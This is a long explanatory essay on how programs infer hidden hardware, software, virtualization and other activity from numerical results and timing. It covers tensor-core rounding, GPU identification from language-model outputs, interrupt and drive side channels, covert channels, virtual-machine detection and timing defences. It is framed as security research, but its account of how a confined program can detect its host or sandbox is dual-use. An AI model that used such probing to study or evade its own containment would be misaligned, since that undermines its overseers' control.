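Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. In FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format that neural networks often use, the largest number is 65,504 and the next one down is 32 less. So (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 is 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) is 0, because −65,503 rounds back to −65,504. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Hawkeye*. They want auditors to be able to repeat a neural network's calculations on other hardware and get exactly the same result.

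Neural networks mainly multiply matrices, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) have special circuits called tensor cores to compute these sums. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that NVIDIA's documentation leaves the order of addition and the rounding "unspecified". But a program that can choose the inputs can work out both.

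Suppose a machine adds eight numbers and we want to know whether it does so in a single chain or in two groups of four. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) set all the inputs to zero except a large number L, its negative −L, and a number r so small that adding it to L changes nothing. They put r first and place L and −L next to each other somewhere after it. In a single chain, adding L always rounds r away before −L is added, so the answer is 0 wherever the pair is. With two groups, the answer is 0 only while L is among the first four numbers. Once L and −L are both in the second group, they cancel there, leaving r from the first group as the answer. Moving the pair along one place at a time therefore shows where the second group begins.

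Badash and colleagues used the same principle on the tensor cores of NVIDIA's Ampere design, which add sixteen products to a running total. For every subset of these seventeen numbers, they compared two runs, one in which the subset's members were large and cancelled each other and one in which they were zero. All the other numbers were tiny in both runs. Among subsets with more than one member, the results agreed only for the running total and the first eight products. The circuit must therefore add those nine numbers together first, and then add the remaining eight products to the result. The later Hopper design adds all sixteen products and the running total in one go.

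Similar inputs show how many digits the circuit keeps. If three of the products are 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ and the rest are zero, the exact sum is 2⁻ᶜ. But the tensor core lines up all the numbers with the largest one, here 1, and drops any digits beyond a certain binary place. Ampere returned 2⁻²⁴ correctly but gave 0 for smaller powers of two. The circuit therefore keeps 24 binary places, one more than the 32-bit format in which it returns the answer. Badash and colleagues then tried a third product equal to three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest place would have given 2⁻²⁴, but the answer was 0, so the circuit cuts off the surplus digits instead of rounding.

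Valpey and colleagues showed that this differs from rounding towards zero, which is how earlier researchers had described it. For example, rounding 1 − 2⁻³⁰ towards zero in the 32-bit format gives the next number below 1, but a tensor core discards the 2⁻³⁰ before subtracting, so it gets exactly 1. Valpey's team wrote the possible designs as logical formulas and used a theorem prover to search for inputs on which the designs would give different results. They then ran those inputs on three generations of GPUs (Volta, Turing and Ampere).

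Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, covered eleven NVIDIA GPUs from five generations, beginning with the V100 of 2017. For 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, they found:

| Design (example) | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 4 | 23 |
| Ampere (A100) | 8 | 24 |
| Ada Lovelace (L40S) | 8 | 24 |
| Hopper (H100) | 16 | 25 |
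| Blackwell (B200) | 16 | 25 |

### Features that nobody thought to test for

Tests like these can only detect features that someone has thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore wrote software models of the tensor cores, based on their first round of tests, and compared them with the real GPUs on large sets of random inputs. The outputs differed, and the differences led the researchers to two features that previous studies had missed.

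One of these features is that the V100 can treat 1.5 × 1.5 differently from 1 × 2.25, though both equal 2.25. If the circuit adds two further products of 2⁻²³ each, the answer is 2.25 + 2⁻²² in the first case and 2.25 in the second. In binary 2.25 is 10.01, and the usual floating-point form is 1.001 × 2¹. The circuit doesn't convert the product of 1.5 and 1.5 to that form before adding, so it keeps one more binary place of the other numbers. The other feature is a special rule for extremely small numbers, which Khattak and Mikaitis discovered only after a user of their software reported a mismatch on GitHub.

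After these corrections, the models agreed with all eleven GPUs to the last bit on every test, including sets of ten million random inputs. In a comparison with the V100 on 100,000 random FP16 sums, a model based on one of the earlier studies was wrong 55.4 per cent of the time, and the new model was wrong 22.5 per cent of the time before it was corrected. Badash and colleagues report that their simulators also matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random matrix multiplications across the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace designs.

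No experiment of this kind can rule out Moore's impostor, the box that behaves differently on press 1,001. A sum of sixteen products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. If a model makes no mistakes on ten million random ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on fewer than about three in ten million inputs from the same source, but that bound may not hold for inputs from elsewhere. In one of the ranges that Khattak and Mikaitis tried, the uncorrected model also made no mistakes in 100,000 attempts, although it lacked the special rule for small numbers.

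Parts of the circuit may also have no effect on any answer. The A100's adder combines nine 26-bit numbers, whose sum could need up to 30 bits. Tests can detect only three of the four extra bits. Khattak and Mikaitis include the fourth because the arithmetic seems to require it, so they rely on background knowledge about how engineers build adders.

### The software above the circuit

Many of the sums in a neural network have hundreds or thousands of terms, far more than a tensor core can add at once. A software library has to divide them up, and how it does so also affects the rounding. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so users can't look up how it divides a sum.

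Yang and colleagues applied their three numbers to a sum of 576 products in cuBLAS on a GB300 GPU. They kept r in position 0 and moved L along the sum, with −L always just after it. The answer was zero until L reached position 192, then r from there on, except when L was in position 383 and −L in 384. The library must therefore have cut the sum into three parts of 192. By repeating such analyses, they built a replacement for cuBLAS's matrix multiplication and compared the two on 110,813 random matrix shapes. The answers were identical to the byte for all but 60 shapes, on which a bug in cuBLAS leaves out the end of a very long sum.

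Yang and colleagues relied on more than the computed answers. Before the numerical experiments began, they narrowed down the candidates by recording which programs cuBLAS launched on the GPU and by using a library feature that reports which method it would choose for a given shape.

### Recognising a remote machine

People who rent access to a language model can't see the hardware that runs it, and a provider might save money by using a cheaper GPU than it advertises. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (ICML 2025), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tried to identify the hardware and software from the model's answers.

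One of Zhang and colleagues' methods for networks that classify images adjusts the pixels of an ordinary picture until the same network labels it differently on two platforms, for instance as a frog with one number format and as a plane with another. The label a provider returns for that picture then shows which of the two platforms it is using. This method proved unreliable for language models, so they asked those models for lists of random words, typically 256 times for each platform. The provider returns each word with the model's scores for the most likely candidates. Zhang and colleagues split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a standard statistical classifier on scores from known platforms.

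This worked well in the "white-box" setting, where the investigators know which model the provider is running and can run it themselves on every candidate platform. In the largest test, the classifier chose between 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of part of the software. It was right 83.9 per cent of the time, against 5.6 per cent for random guessing. In simpler tests it was right up to 100 per cent of the time. In the largest test, it was always right about the nine combinations that used BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than FP16, but only 64 to 74 per cent of the time about the nine that used FP16.

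The perfect score for BF16 seems odd because Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of two of the three GPUs, the A100 and the L40S, give identical answers in that format. The difference probably comes from the software. Yang and colleagues found that the way cuBLAS divides a sum depends partly on the GPU's generation, so two GPUs with identical circuits may still add the same numbers in different orders. If this is right, the classifier was recognising how a library behaves on each chip, and a provider could alter that behaviour without changing the hardware.

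The method fails when two platforms do the same arithmetic in the same order. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which is a GPU of the same generation, or tell one version of NVIDIA's CUDA software from another on the same GPU. They also had to know how many requests the provider was processing together, since this affects the rounding. A provider that wanted to hide its hardware could flip a few random bits in the scores.

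Results were much weaker in the "black-box" setting, where the investigators don't have the provider's model and have to train the classifier on other models. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify only the number format in this setting, not the GPU. For language models, the classifier chose between four formats with an accuracy of 22.7 to 60.3 per cent, which ranges from slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing to 2.4 times that level. Results were better for image classifiers, with an average score of up to 0.677, compared with 0.144 for guessing. Zhang and colleagues report results of up to three times chance in the abstract, but three to five times in the main text. Either way, these results don't justify accusing a provider of using the wrong GPU.

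### Different silicon, same answers

The more completely investigators recover a machine's arithmetic from its answers, the easier it is to reproduce those answers on different hardware. If they overcame all these problems and recovered the arithmetic to the last bit, they could write a program that does the same arithmetic on another machine. Badash and colleagues have written such a simulator for ordinary processors. Running it, an Apple M4 Pro took about 51 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices as an Ampere tensor core would. If the simulator is exact, someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether they came from the Apple processor or the GPU.

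Different chips can also give identical answers without one deliberately imitating the other. Khattak and Mikaitis found identical arithmetic in the L40S, a data-centre chip, and the consumer-grade RTX 1000, whose answers agreed on ten million random inputs. The H100 and the B200 belong to different generations but give the same answers for 16-bit inputs. For 8-bit inputs, the H100 keeps 13 binary places and the B200 keeps 25, but this difference appears only when a program uses each chip's special 8-bit instructions. With an older instruction that both accept, the chips convert the inputs to 16 bits first, so the difference disappears.

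Answers can still rule out a great deal. If they have the rounding errors of an A100, they didn't come from a V100 running its usual software. Concluding that they came from an A100 also requires assuming that nobody is imitating one, which is often reasonable for hardware. At its rated peak speed, an A100 would need about half a millisecond for the multiplication that took the Apple processor 51 seconds, so a provider that wanted to save money would be unlikely to emulate it. Imitating software slows the computation much less. The replacement that Yang and colleagues wrote for cuBLAS gives the same answers at 56 to 93 per cent of the original's speed on large multiplications.

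Unless a defect makes one particular chip miscalculate, numerical results identify the arithmetic used but not the chip that performed it. This suits the auditors Badash and colleagues have in mind, who want to reproduce a provider's results on their own processor. If every bit matches, they know that the provider did the calculation correctly, but not what hardware it ran on.

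## The operating system and the virtual machine beneath a program

An operating system can pause a program in the middle of a calculation and resume it with every value intact, so the pauses don't change the program's results. But they take time, and a program that can read a clock can detect the gaps.

Most of these pauses are caused by interrupts. When a packet arrives from the network, for example, the network card signals one of the processor's cores, the units that each run their own stream of instructions. The core puts aside the program it was running, runs a short piece of operating system code called a handler, and then usually resumes the program. Interrupts also come from other cores and from timers inside the processor, which let the operating system share a core among several programs. Each interrupt typically delays the program by a few microseconds.

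### Counting loops

Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, measured these losses with a program that repeatedly adds one to a counter and reads the clock. Every 5 milliseconds, the program records the count and starts again from zero. The count reached about 27,000 when little else was happening and fell to about 21,000 at busy moments. If lost time was the only cause of the drop, the program was running for about 3.9 of the 5 milliseconds at those moments.

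The program ran inside a web page while the browser loaded another site in a different tab. The page had no access to that tab, but loading a site sets off interrupts from the network card and other devices, and a site tends to load similarly each time. Amazon's home page, for instance, caused most of its activity in the first two seconds, with further bursts after about five and ten seconds.

Cook and colleagues recorded 100 traces, each lasting 15 seconds, for each of 100 popular websites. They trained a neural network on most of the traces and tested it on the rest. In Chrome on Linux, it identified the correct site 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was at least 91.9 per cent across Chrome, Firefox and Safari on various systems. Running a chat program and playing music at the same time reduced the Chrome result only to 93.4 per cent. In a harder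 test, they added 5,000 other sites that the network had to label "not on the list". It was right 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for always giving that label.

The program could infer from the counts alone that something kept taking processor time away from it, but to identify the website it also needed a collection of traces that someone had already labelled.

### Interrupts or the cache?

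The loop counter was a simplified version of a program by Anatoly Shusterman and colleagues. Their program repeatedly read through an array as large as the processor's biggest cache and counted the passes. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A loading website pushes some of the array out of the cache, which should slow the reading. The program identified websites with up to 91.4 per cent accuracy, and researchers generally accepted that it did so by measuring the cache.

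Cook (2024), in *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story*, recalls that he was trying to reproduce this result for a university course when he replaced the array with a plain counter. The predictions improved, and nobody could explain why. His team later compared the two programs on the same machine, with and without deliberate disturbances. The figures are the percentages of sites correctly identified:

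| Program | No added noise | Cache noise | Interrupt noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts loops | 95.7 | 92.6 | 62.0 |
| Reads through the array | 78.4 | 76.2 | 55.3 |

Disturbing the cache made little difference even to the program designed to measure it, while extra interrupts badly affected both programs. Using the array may have made the measurements worse because it tracks time too coarsely. The program could read through the array at most 32 times in 5 milliseconds, or once every 156 microseconds, so an interrupt of a few microseconds would often leave the count unchanged.

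Cook and colleagues then ruled out other explanations, keeping each change in place as they made the next. Their loop counter initially identified sites with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Fixing the processor's speed reduced this to 94.2 per cent, and confining the counter and the browser to separate cores reduced it to 94.0. Sending device interrupts to a third core reduced it more, to 88.2 per cent. Linux doesn't let users move every kind of interrupt, and those that remained were enough to identify most of the sites.

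In their most direct test, Cook and colleagues recorded every interrupt they could trace inside the operating system and compared the times with gaps in a program's execution on the same core. When Turbo Boost, a feature that temporarily speeds up Intel processors, was switched off, interrupts accounted for more than 99 per cent of the gaps longer than 100 nanoseconds. When it was on, many gaps had no matching interrupt, which they did not explain.

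Shusterman's predictions were accurate even though the accepted explanation for them was mostly wrong. According to Cook's essay, reliable predictions of what a user is doing show that a signal exists but don't identify its cause. Anyone who believed the original explanation would have defended the cache, which barely helps.

A confined program could have discovered part of this by itself. If it had stopped reading the array and still recognised websites, it could have concluded that the cache was not essential. But redirecting interrupts and recording them inside the operating system both require control of the layer below. Without that control, the program could have kept making excellent predictions but would have had no good way to choose between the remaining explanations.

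### Waiting for the drive

Storage delays can also reveal what else the machine is doing. *FROST* (Weissteiner, Weiser and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that measures these delays from inside a browser. Browsers give each website a private area for files without asking the user's permission. The page stores a file there that is too large to fit in the computer's memory, so nearly every read goes to the solid-state drive. It then times reads from random places in the file. When the user opens another site or an application, that program's files come from the same drive, so the page's reads take longer.

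A neural network given ten seconds of these delays identified which of 50 websites the user had opened, with an F1 score of 88.95 per cent. F1 combines the proportion of a model's identifications that are right with the proportion of cases it finds. For ten Mac applications, the score was 95.83 per cent. These scores are impressive, but they represent very little information. Identifying one of 50 equally likely sites takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so the delays revealed little more than half a bit per second.

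To find out how fast information could pass through the drive at best, Weissteiner and colleagues wrote a second program that cooperated with the page. It kept the drive busy to send a one and left it alone to send a zero. On Linux it sent 1,250 bits a second, of which about 10 per cent arrived wrong. If r is the rate of sending and p the proportion of errors, the useful rate is

r × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)],

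which here is 662 bits per second. A megabyte would take more than three hours. The equivalent rate on a Mac was 719 bits per second, or 892 if the user could be persuaded to select a large file for the page to read. When the sender was itself a web page, the rate dropped to about 65.

Delay spikes of more than a millisecond, unrelated to the drive, appeared at regular intervals, probably because of how the operating system shares out processor time. Weissteiner and colleagues replaced them with the average of the surrounding readings. Cook's team had based its whole method on similar disturbances.

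The page could infer that something was using the drive but not how the drive worked. Even the evidence that the drive caused the delays came from measurements inside the operating system. In *Secret Spilling Drive*, Juffinger, Rauscher and colleagues had earlier observed similar delays with an ordinary program outside the browser. They modified the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to record when it sent each command to the drive and when the drive reported that it had finished. The delays varied by much more than the total time spent in the kernel, so the variation had to come from the drive. Without such access, a page can't confirm that its file is on a drive at all. Weissteiner's team found that one computer kept the browser's files in memory, where the method would have measured nothing useful.

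### A computer made of software

The operating system may itself be running on a virtual machine, an imitation of a computer maintained by a lower program called a virtual machine monitor. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out three conditions for such a monitor. Programs must have the same effects in the virtual machine as on the real one. The real processor must execute most of their instructions directly, so that they lose little speed. The monitor must keep control of memory and other resources.

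The second condition excludes emulators that work through every instruction in software. It also means that a test based on rounding errors can give information about the physical processor from inside a virtual machine. That processor still does the arithmetic, even though the operating system may have only virtual drives and a fraction of the real memory.

Popek and Goldberg allowed two exceptions to the first condition. A program may find less memory than the real machine has, and its timing may differ because the monitor and any other virtual machines on the same hardware also use the processor. Cook and colleagues found that the timing difference can be considerable. When they put the loop counter and the browser in separate virtual machines, on top of all their other precautions, accuracy rose from 88.2 to 91.6 per cent. They suggest that the gaps grew longer because the real machine's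 operating system and the virtual machine's both had to handle each interrupt.

Popek and Goldberg also proved when a monitor of this kind is possible. They considered processors with a supervisor mode for the operating system and a user mode for ordinary programs. An instruction is privileged if it works in supervisor mode but causes a "trap" in user mode, where the processor stops and passes control to the software below. An instruction is sensitive if it can change the mode or the allocation of memory, or if its result depends on them. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* summarizes their theorem as the requirement that all sensitive operations be privileged.

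Memory addresses show why this works. A program numbers its memory cells from 0, and the processor adds an offset to get the real position. If the offset is 10,000, the program's cell 500 is at position 10,500. If the monitor moves the program's memory and changes the offset to 50,000, an ordinary instruction that adds the contents of cells 500 and 501 still gets the same answer. An instruction that returns the offset would get a different answer, so it counts as sensitive. If it traps, the monitor can supply the number the program would have received on a machine of its own.

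An operating system in a virtual machine runs in user mode, so its sensitive instructions trap if they are privileged. Its other instructions give the same results wherever they run. Each step on the virtual machine therefore corresponds to a step on the real one, and any sequence of steps corresponds to a sequence on the real one.

The Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10 computer, for example, failed the test. It had an instruction for returning from supervisor to user mode, which an operating system would use to switch to an ordinary program. This instruction did not trap in user mode, so a monitor running the operating system in that mode would not have detected the switch. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and designers have found ways to virtualize computers that fail it. VMware's monitor translated an operating system's code into a safe form before running it.

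### Steps without dates

The correspondence between the two machines concerns the order of their states and not when each state occurs. This leads to an argument that applies to any deterministic program, whatever is running it. If sₙ is the program's complete state after n steps and xₙ is whatever input it reads next, then

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ, xₙ).

Suppose the host computes state n at time tₙ. The equation doesn't include tₙ, so the same inputs produce the same states on any schedule, with or without pauses. The program's memory is part of its state, so any conclusion it had reached about its own speed would also be the same. The essay *mathematical consciousness* applies this to a simulated brain. If a computer takes twenty minutes to simulate ten minutes of brain activity, the simulated person still experiences ten minutes.

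The argument fails if the inputs depend on the host's schedule. A hardware clock reading does, and the step at which a message arrives or another program's running count may too. Removing the timer may not be enough, since Zhang, Kim and colleagues found instructions on some Intel processors that reveal part of the processor's internal state without measuring time.

Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the idea further than the equation permits. Its main character, Paul Durham, runs a simulated person, called a Copy, of himself. The Copy's state ten seconds ahead is computed first and the intervening states are then computed in reverse, but the Copy experiences the ten seconds in their normal order. However, calculating s₁₀ generally requires s₉, which in turn requires s₈. The web page *Dust* objects that nobody could produce a final state complete with memories of the ten seconds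 without first working out what happened in them, and Egan has agreed that this would almost certainly be impossible. The host can change the program's speed and pause it, but it generally can't compute the states out of order.

A host that had already computed and stored the program's states could load them back into memory in any order. Philosophers of mind would have to judge whether this would count as running the program again, let alone as giving a Copy an experience.

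### The cost of a false clock

Most programs need to know the time, so a host usually can't hide its delays by removing the clock, but it can make the clock less accurate, as browsers already do. Chrome rounds its clock to a tenth of a millisecond and adds a little random variation, so an interval that a page measures as 5 milliseconds may really be anything from 4.8 to 5.2. This didn't stop Cook's program.

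Cook and colleagues therefore designed a clock that stops for a random time and then jumps forward by a random amount. With this clock, an apparent 5 milliseconds could be anything up to about 100, and the program's accuracy fell from 96.6 per cent to 1.0 per cent, the same as guessing. Measuring over longer intervals raised accuracy only slightly, to 1.9 per cent at 100 milliseconds and 5.2 per cent at 500. A clock that advanced in regular steps of 100 milliseconds was a much less effective defence, leaving accuracy at 86.0 per cent, because the program could still measure each whole step exactly.

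This is a form of fuzzy time, and it hides brief events much better than averages. The randomised clock is never wrong by much more than a tenth of a second. Over an hour, a program could therefore still measure its average speed to better than one part in 10,000, even though it could no longer detect individual interrupts.

Another approach leaves the clock alone and adds noise to whatever the program is timing. Cook and colleagues wrote a browser extension that set off thousands of unnecessary interrupts. This was less effective, as the program still identified 62.0 per cent of the sites. The extension also made pages take 15.7 per cent longer to load.

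Time protection aims to prevent programs from affecting one another's timing at all. The operating system either gives each program its own share of a resource, such as the cache, or clears the resource between programs' turns and makes every switch take the same amount of time. Dividing a resource wastes capacity because a program can't use another's idle share. Time protection also works only for resources that the system can divide or clear. Cook and colleagues concluded that keeping all interrupts away from a program might require a major redesign of the operating system.

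Deterministic execution goes furthest in hiding the host's timing. The system replaces the clock with a count of the program's own steps and delivers each input at a step fixed in advance. No xₙ then depends on the host's schedule, so the argument from the equation applies in full, and the program can't discover how fast the host is. But a video call or a game needs some connection to real time. If the program has several parts running in parallel, the system also has to fix the order in which they affect one another, since otherwise one part could act as a clock for the rest. Fixing the order forces the faster parts to wait.

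In *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues were much more pessimistic about concealment. They concluded that a monitor could not feasibly make a virtual machine indistinguishable from real hardware to someone determined to find a difference. Monitors are fast because their designers concentrate on common operations and let some rare ones become very slow, so their pattern of fast and slow operations differs from that of real hardware. People had therefore been wrong to assume that a monitor that ran all the right software at nearly full speed must be close to indistinguishable from real hardware.

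A monitor could try to hide its extra work by holding back the program's clock. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that the clock must stay consistent with everything else whose speed the program can observe. Correcting one delay makes any uncorrected ones stand out more, and a monitor that keeps correcting them ends up simulating the whole machine cycle by cycle. The researchers estimate that an ordinary emulator slows a program by a factor of about 10 and a cycle-accurate simulator by about 25,000, which would stretch a day's computing to 68 years. They think adding randomness wouldn't help, because it would be another difference from real hardware.

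The success of Cook's randomised clock is consistent with this because the clock has a different aim. Garfinkel and colleagues were considering a monitor that has to pass for a particular kind of real machine. A fuzzy or deterministic clock only has to withhold information, so it still works if the program detects an artificial layer beneath it but can't identify what is hidden. Concealment is far easier than imitation, and it is usually enough to protect secrets.

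Garfinkel and colleagues also expected detection to become less useful, because businesses were moving much of their ordinary work onto virtual machines. Detecting a virtual machine would then reveal very little about what the machine was used for.

### Messages from outside

A program that can communicate with the outside may be able to detect even a perfect imitation of its local hardware. Suppose a host runs ten times slower than the machine it imitates and slows the program's clock to match, so that all timings on the machine agree. If a correspondent elsewhere sends one message every second, ten will arrive in each second measured by the program's clock.

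The host could hold the messages back and deliver them at the expected rate. After an hour of real time, the correspondent would have sent 3,600 messages and the program would have received 360, leaving 3,240 in the queue. The correspondent would also have waited ten times as long as expected for each reply and could mention the delay in a message. The host would then have to rewrite messages to hide the slowdown.

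Garfinkel and colleagues argue that a virtual machine can use nearly any communication from outside as a clock. The more time a host spends making local timing accurate, the further it falls behind the rest of the world. They therefore regard cycle-accurate simulation as a dead end for any machine connected to a network.

However, a second clock gives the program only the ratio between two rates. If the ratio is wrong, the local clock may be slow or the correspondent's may be fast, and the program cannot conclude anything about its own host without some reason to trust one of them. The host could also avoid the discrepancy by simulating the correspondent, but it would then have to simulate everyone else the program might hear from.

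## Caches, disc drives and memory chips mapped by timing

A program that counts interrupts or times a busy drive can learn what a machine is doing, but very little about how it is built. To learn about a device's structure, the program has to choose requests whose delays depend on that structure. Researchers have done this with caches, disc drives and memory chips, on machines where nobody was falsifying the clock.

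### The rule inside a cache

A processor could carry out hundreds of simple instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from main memory, so it has several caches, usually L1, L2 and L3 in order of increasing size and delay. Memory is divided into small blocks, and each cache is divided into sets. Each set has a fixed number of lines, each of which holds one block, and any given block can go into only one set. A program's request for a block is a hit if the block is in the cache and a miss if the processor has to fetch it from somewhere slower. If the set is full, the new block replaces an old one chosen by the cache's replacement policy.

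Suppose a cache set has two lines and a program reads blocks A, B, A and C in that order. If the cache discards the least recently used block, C displaces B. If it discards the block that arrived first, C displaces A. The program can find out which happened by reading A again, since a slow read means A is gone.

Manufacturers document cache replacement policies poorly. *CacheQuery* (Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2019) recovered several of them from Intel processors. The paper's tool, also called CacheQuery, takes a cache set and a sequence such as A B C A. It assigns each letter a real memory address in that set, loads the addresses in order, counts the clock cycles for each load and reports a hit or a miss. This converts noisy delays into the two-valued results that a program for learning automata needs.

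If the learner worked directly from these answers, it would have to learn which blocks are in the cache as well as the policy. A second program, Polca, prevents this by tracking the contents itself. The learner only sends "use line 2" or "free a line", and Polca reports which line the cache freed.

To find which block a new block X displaces from a set that holds A, B, C and D, Polca loads those four blocks, then X, and then A again. It repeats the whole sequence with B as the last block, then with C and then with D, starting afresh each time. The block that misses is the one that X displaced. Polca can't test all four in one run because a miss changes the contents, as with the file cache.

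The learner is derived from L* and needs a substitute for the teacher. Once it has a guess with n states, it runs a set of tests that no other policy with up to n + k states could pass. Vila and colleagues can therefore guarantee that a guess that passes is correct unless the true policy has more than n + k states. The set of tests grows exponentially with k. On simulated caches, k = 1 was enough to expose every wrong guess.

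They then tried three Intel processors, with these results:

| Processor | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell (i7-4790) | Pseudo-LRU, 8 lines | Pseudo-LRU, 8 lines | not learned |
| Skylake (i5-6500) | Pseudo-LRU, 8 lines | New1, 4 lines | New2, 4 lines |
| Kaby Lake (i7-8550U) | Pseudo-LRU, 8 lines | New1, 4 lines | New2, 4 lines |

Pseudo-LRU approximates discarding the least recently used block, with less bookkeeping. It arranges the eight lines at the ends of a tree with seven forks, and a bit at each fork shows which side to discard from next. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, matching the 128 states the learner found. Tracking the exact order of use would have required 8! = 40,320 states.

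New1 and New2 are two policies that nobody had previously documented. Under New1, each line has an age from 0 to 3. A hit sets a line's age to 0, and a miss replaces the first line with age 3 and gives the new block age 1. If no line now has age 3, the cache raises the ages of all the other lines until one does. For example, if the ages are 3, 3, 3, 0, three misses change them to 1, 3, 3, 0, then to 1, 1, 3, 0, and then to 1, 1, 1, 0. No line now has age 3, so the cache raises the ages of the other three lines by 2, giving 3, 3, 1, 2, and the next miss will replace the block in the first line.

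The learner produces a table with 160 states rather than a description like this. Vila and colleagues obtained the description by having another program fill in the blanks in a template, which took nearly ten hours for New1 and 26 for New2. They based the template on the terms hardware designers use to describe such policies, including, for instance, what happens to a line's age after a hit. It can't express pseudo-LRU, which has no separate age for each line. The table therefore required much less background knowledge than the description.

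### Where the cache learner failed

Each set in the Haswell processor's L3 cache has 16 lines, and for many policies the number of states grows roughly exponentially with the number of lines. On the other two processors, the researchers used an Intel feature for dividing up the cache to reduce each set to four lines, but the Haswell chip doesn't have that feature. One group of its sets also produced different results for the same sequence.

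Even on the newer processors, they learned the L3 policy for only 16 of the 1,024 sets in each section of the cache. These "leader" sets have a fixed policy. The other sets switch between policies depending on how well the leaders perform, and measurements of them were inconsistent too. The learning method assumes that the system being tested is deterministic. A set whose rule depends on events elsewhere in the cache may be deterministic as part of the whole cache, but an experimenter who watches only that set can't predict its behavior.

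Every experiment has to begin from the same state, and on some caches emptying and refilling the set did not achieve this, so the researchers had to find a sequence of reads that did by hand. If they chose a wrong sequence, the same question later got a different answer and the learner stopped with an error, so they knew the sequence was wrong.

CacheQuery also has access that a confined program would lack. It runs inside the operating system's kernel and temporarily turns off the processor's other cores, frequency scaling and prefetchers, which load data that a program seems likely to need. It requires knowledge of which addresses share a set, and it repeats measurements to reduce noise. Vila and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might depend on signals from the prefetchers or other caches, in which case they would have recovered only how it behaves without those signals.

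### From a delay to a position on a disc

A hard disk stores data on both sides of one or more spinning platters. Each recording surface has its own head, and all the heads move in and out together on one arm. A surface has many circular tracks, each divided into sectors that traditionally hold 512 bytes. In older drives, the tracks at the same distance from the centre on every surface form a cylinder. The drive presents its storage to the operating system as a single sequence of numbered sectors, which hides this physical layout.

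A disc spinning at 7,200 revolutions a minute takes 8.33 milliseconds to turn once. If a track has 150 sectors, a new one reaches the head every 0.056 milliseconds and a sector 40 places ahead arrives after 2.2 milliseconds, so the delay can measure a sector's position. But the disc keeps turning while the computer and the drive process each request. Talagala (1999), in *Characterizing Large Storage Systems*, gives the example of a drive that needs at least 2 milliseconds for this, during which 36 sectors pass the head. The drive can catch a sector 40 places ahead, but one 30 places ahead has already passed and takes another full turn to come back, making the delay about 10 milliseconds.

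Talagala's program, Skippy, uses this effect. It writes one sector, moves forward and writes another, and each step is one sector longer than the last. If R is the time for one turn and t is the number of sectors per track, the delay for a step of s sectors within a track is approximately

sR/t + R if s is less than 36, and sR/t if s is more than 36.

The delay rises steadily, drops by a full turn at step 36 and starts rising again. The size of the drop gives R, the slope gives R/t, and the lowest point gives the minimum delay of 2 milliseconds.

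Some steps also cross from one track to the next. If the next track is on another surface in the same cylinder, the drive switches heads, which adds 0.7 milliseconds in this example. If it is in the next cylinder, the arm has to move, which adds 2.1 milliseconds. The graph therefore has small jumps for head switches and larger ones for cylinder switches.

The larger jumps show how many surfaces the drive has. After step s, Skippy has reached sector s(s + 1)/2. The drive in the example has 15 surfaces, so a cylinder has 15 × 150 = 2,250 sectors. Skippy first crosses into a new cylinder at step 67, at sector 2,278, and crosses into another at step 95, at sector 4,560. These points are 2,282 sectors, or 15.2 tracks, apart, so someone who didn't know the number of surfaces could conclude that there were 15.

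Talagala ran Skippy on seven real drives. For the IBM UltraStar XP, she could compare her results with the manufacturer's figures:

| | Skippy | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one turn | 8.39 ms | 8.33 ms |
| Head switch | 0.87 ms | 0.85 ms |
| Cylinder switch | 2.19 ms | 2.17 ms |
| Recording surfaces | 18 | 18 |

She gives two values for the number of sectors per track, 181.9 and 186.15, on either side of the true 184.

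A few of the jumps on the real graph went down instead of up. Just before the big drop, which came at step 47 on this drive, some steps that crossed to another surface took much less time than their neighbours. Manufacturers start each track a little later than the previous one, so that the drive has time to switch heads before the next sector arrives. Talagala realised that this offset was sometimes just long enough for the drive to catch a sector it would otherwise have missed. She used the first such case, at step 33, to split the minimum delay into about 0.6 milliseconds for the drive to position its head and about 1.6 milliseconds for the computer and the electronics to handle the request.

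Two of the Seagate drives seemed to have an odd number of surfaces, 9 and 21, which surprised the researcher because it meant that one side of a platter held no data. Manufacturers then often reserved a surface for signals that guided the heads. If that is the explanation, each drive was using the surface all the time, but no request for data could reach it.

### Why newer drives defeat Skippy

Skippy's method of counting surfaces assumes that a drive fills one cylinder before moving its arm. In *Discovering Hard Disk Physical Geometry through Microbenchmarking*, Wong (2019) reports that nearly all drives made since about 2000 use a different arrangement. He measured 17 models, from a 1989 drive of 45 megabytes to a 2015 drive of 5 terabytes.

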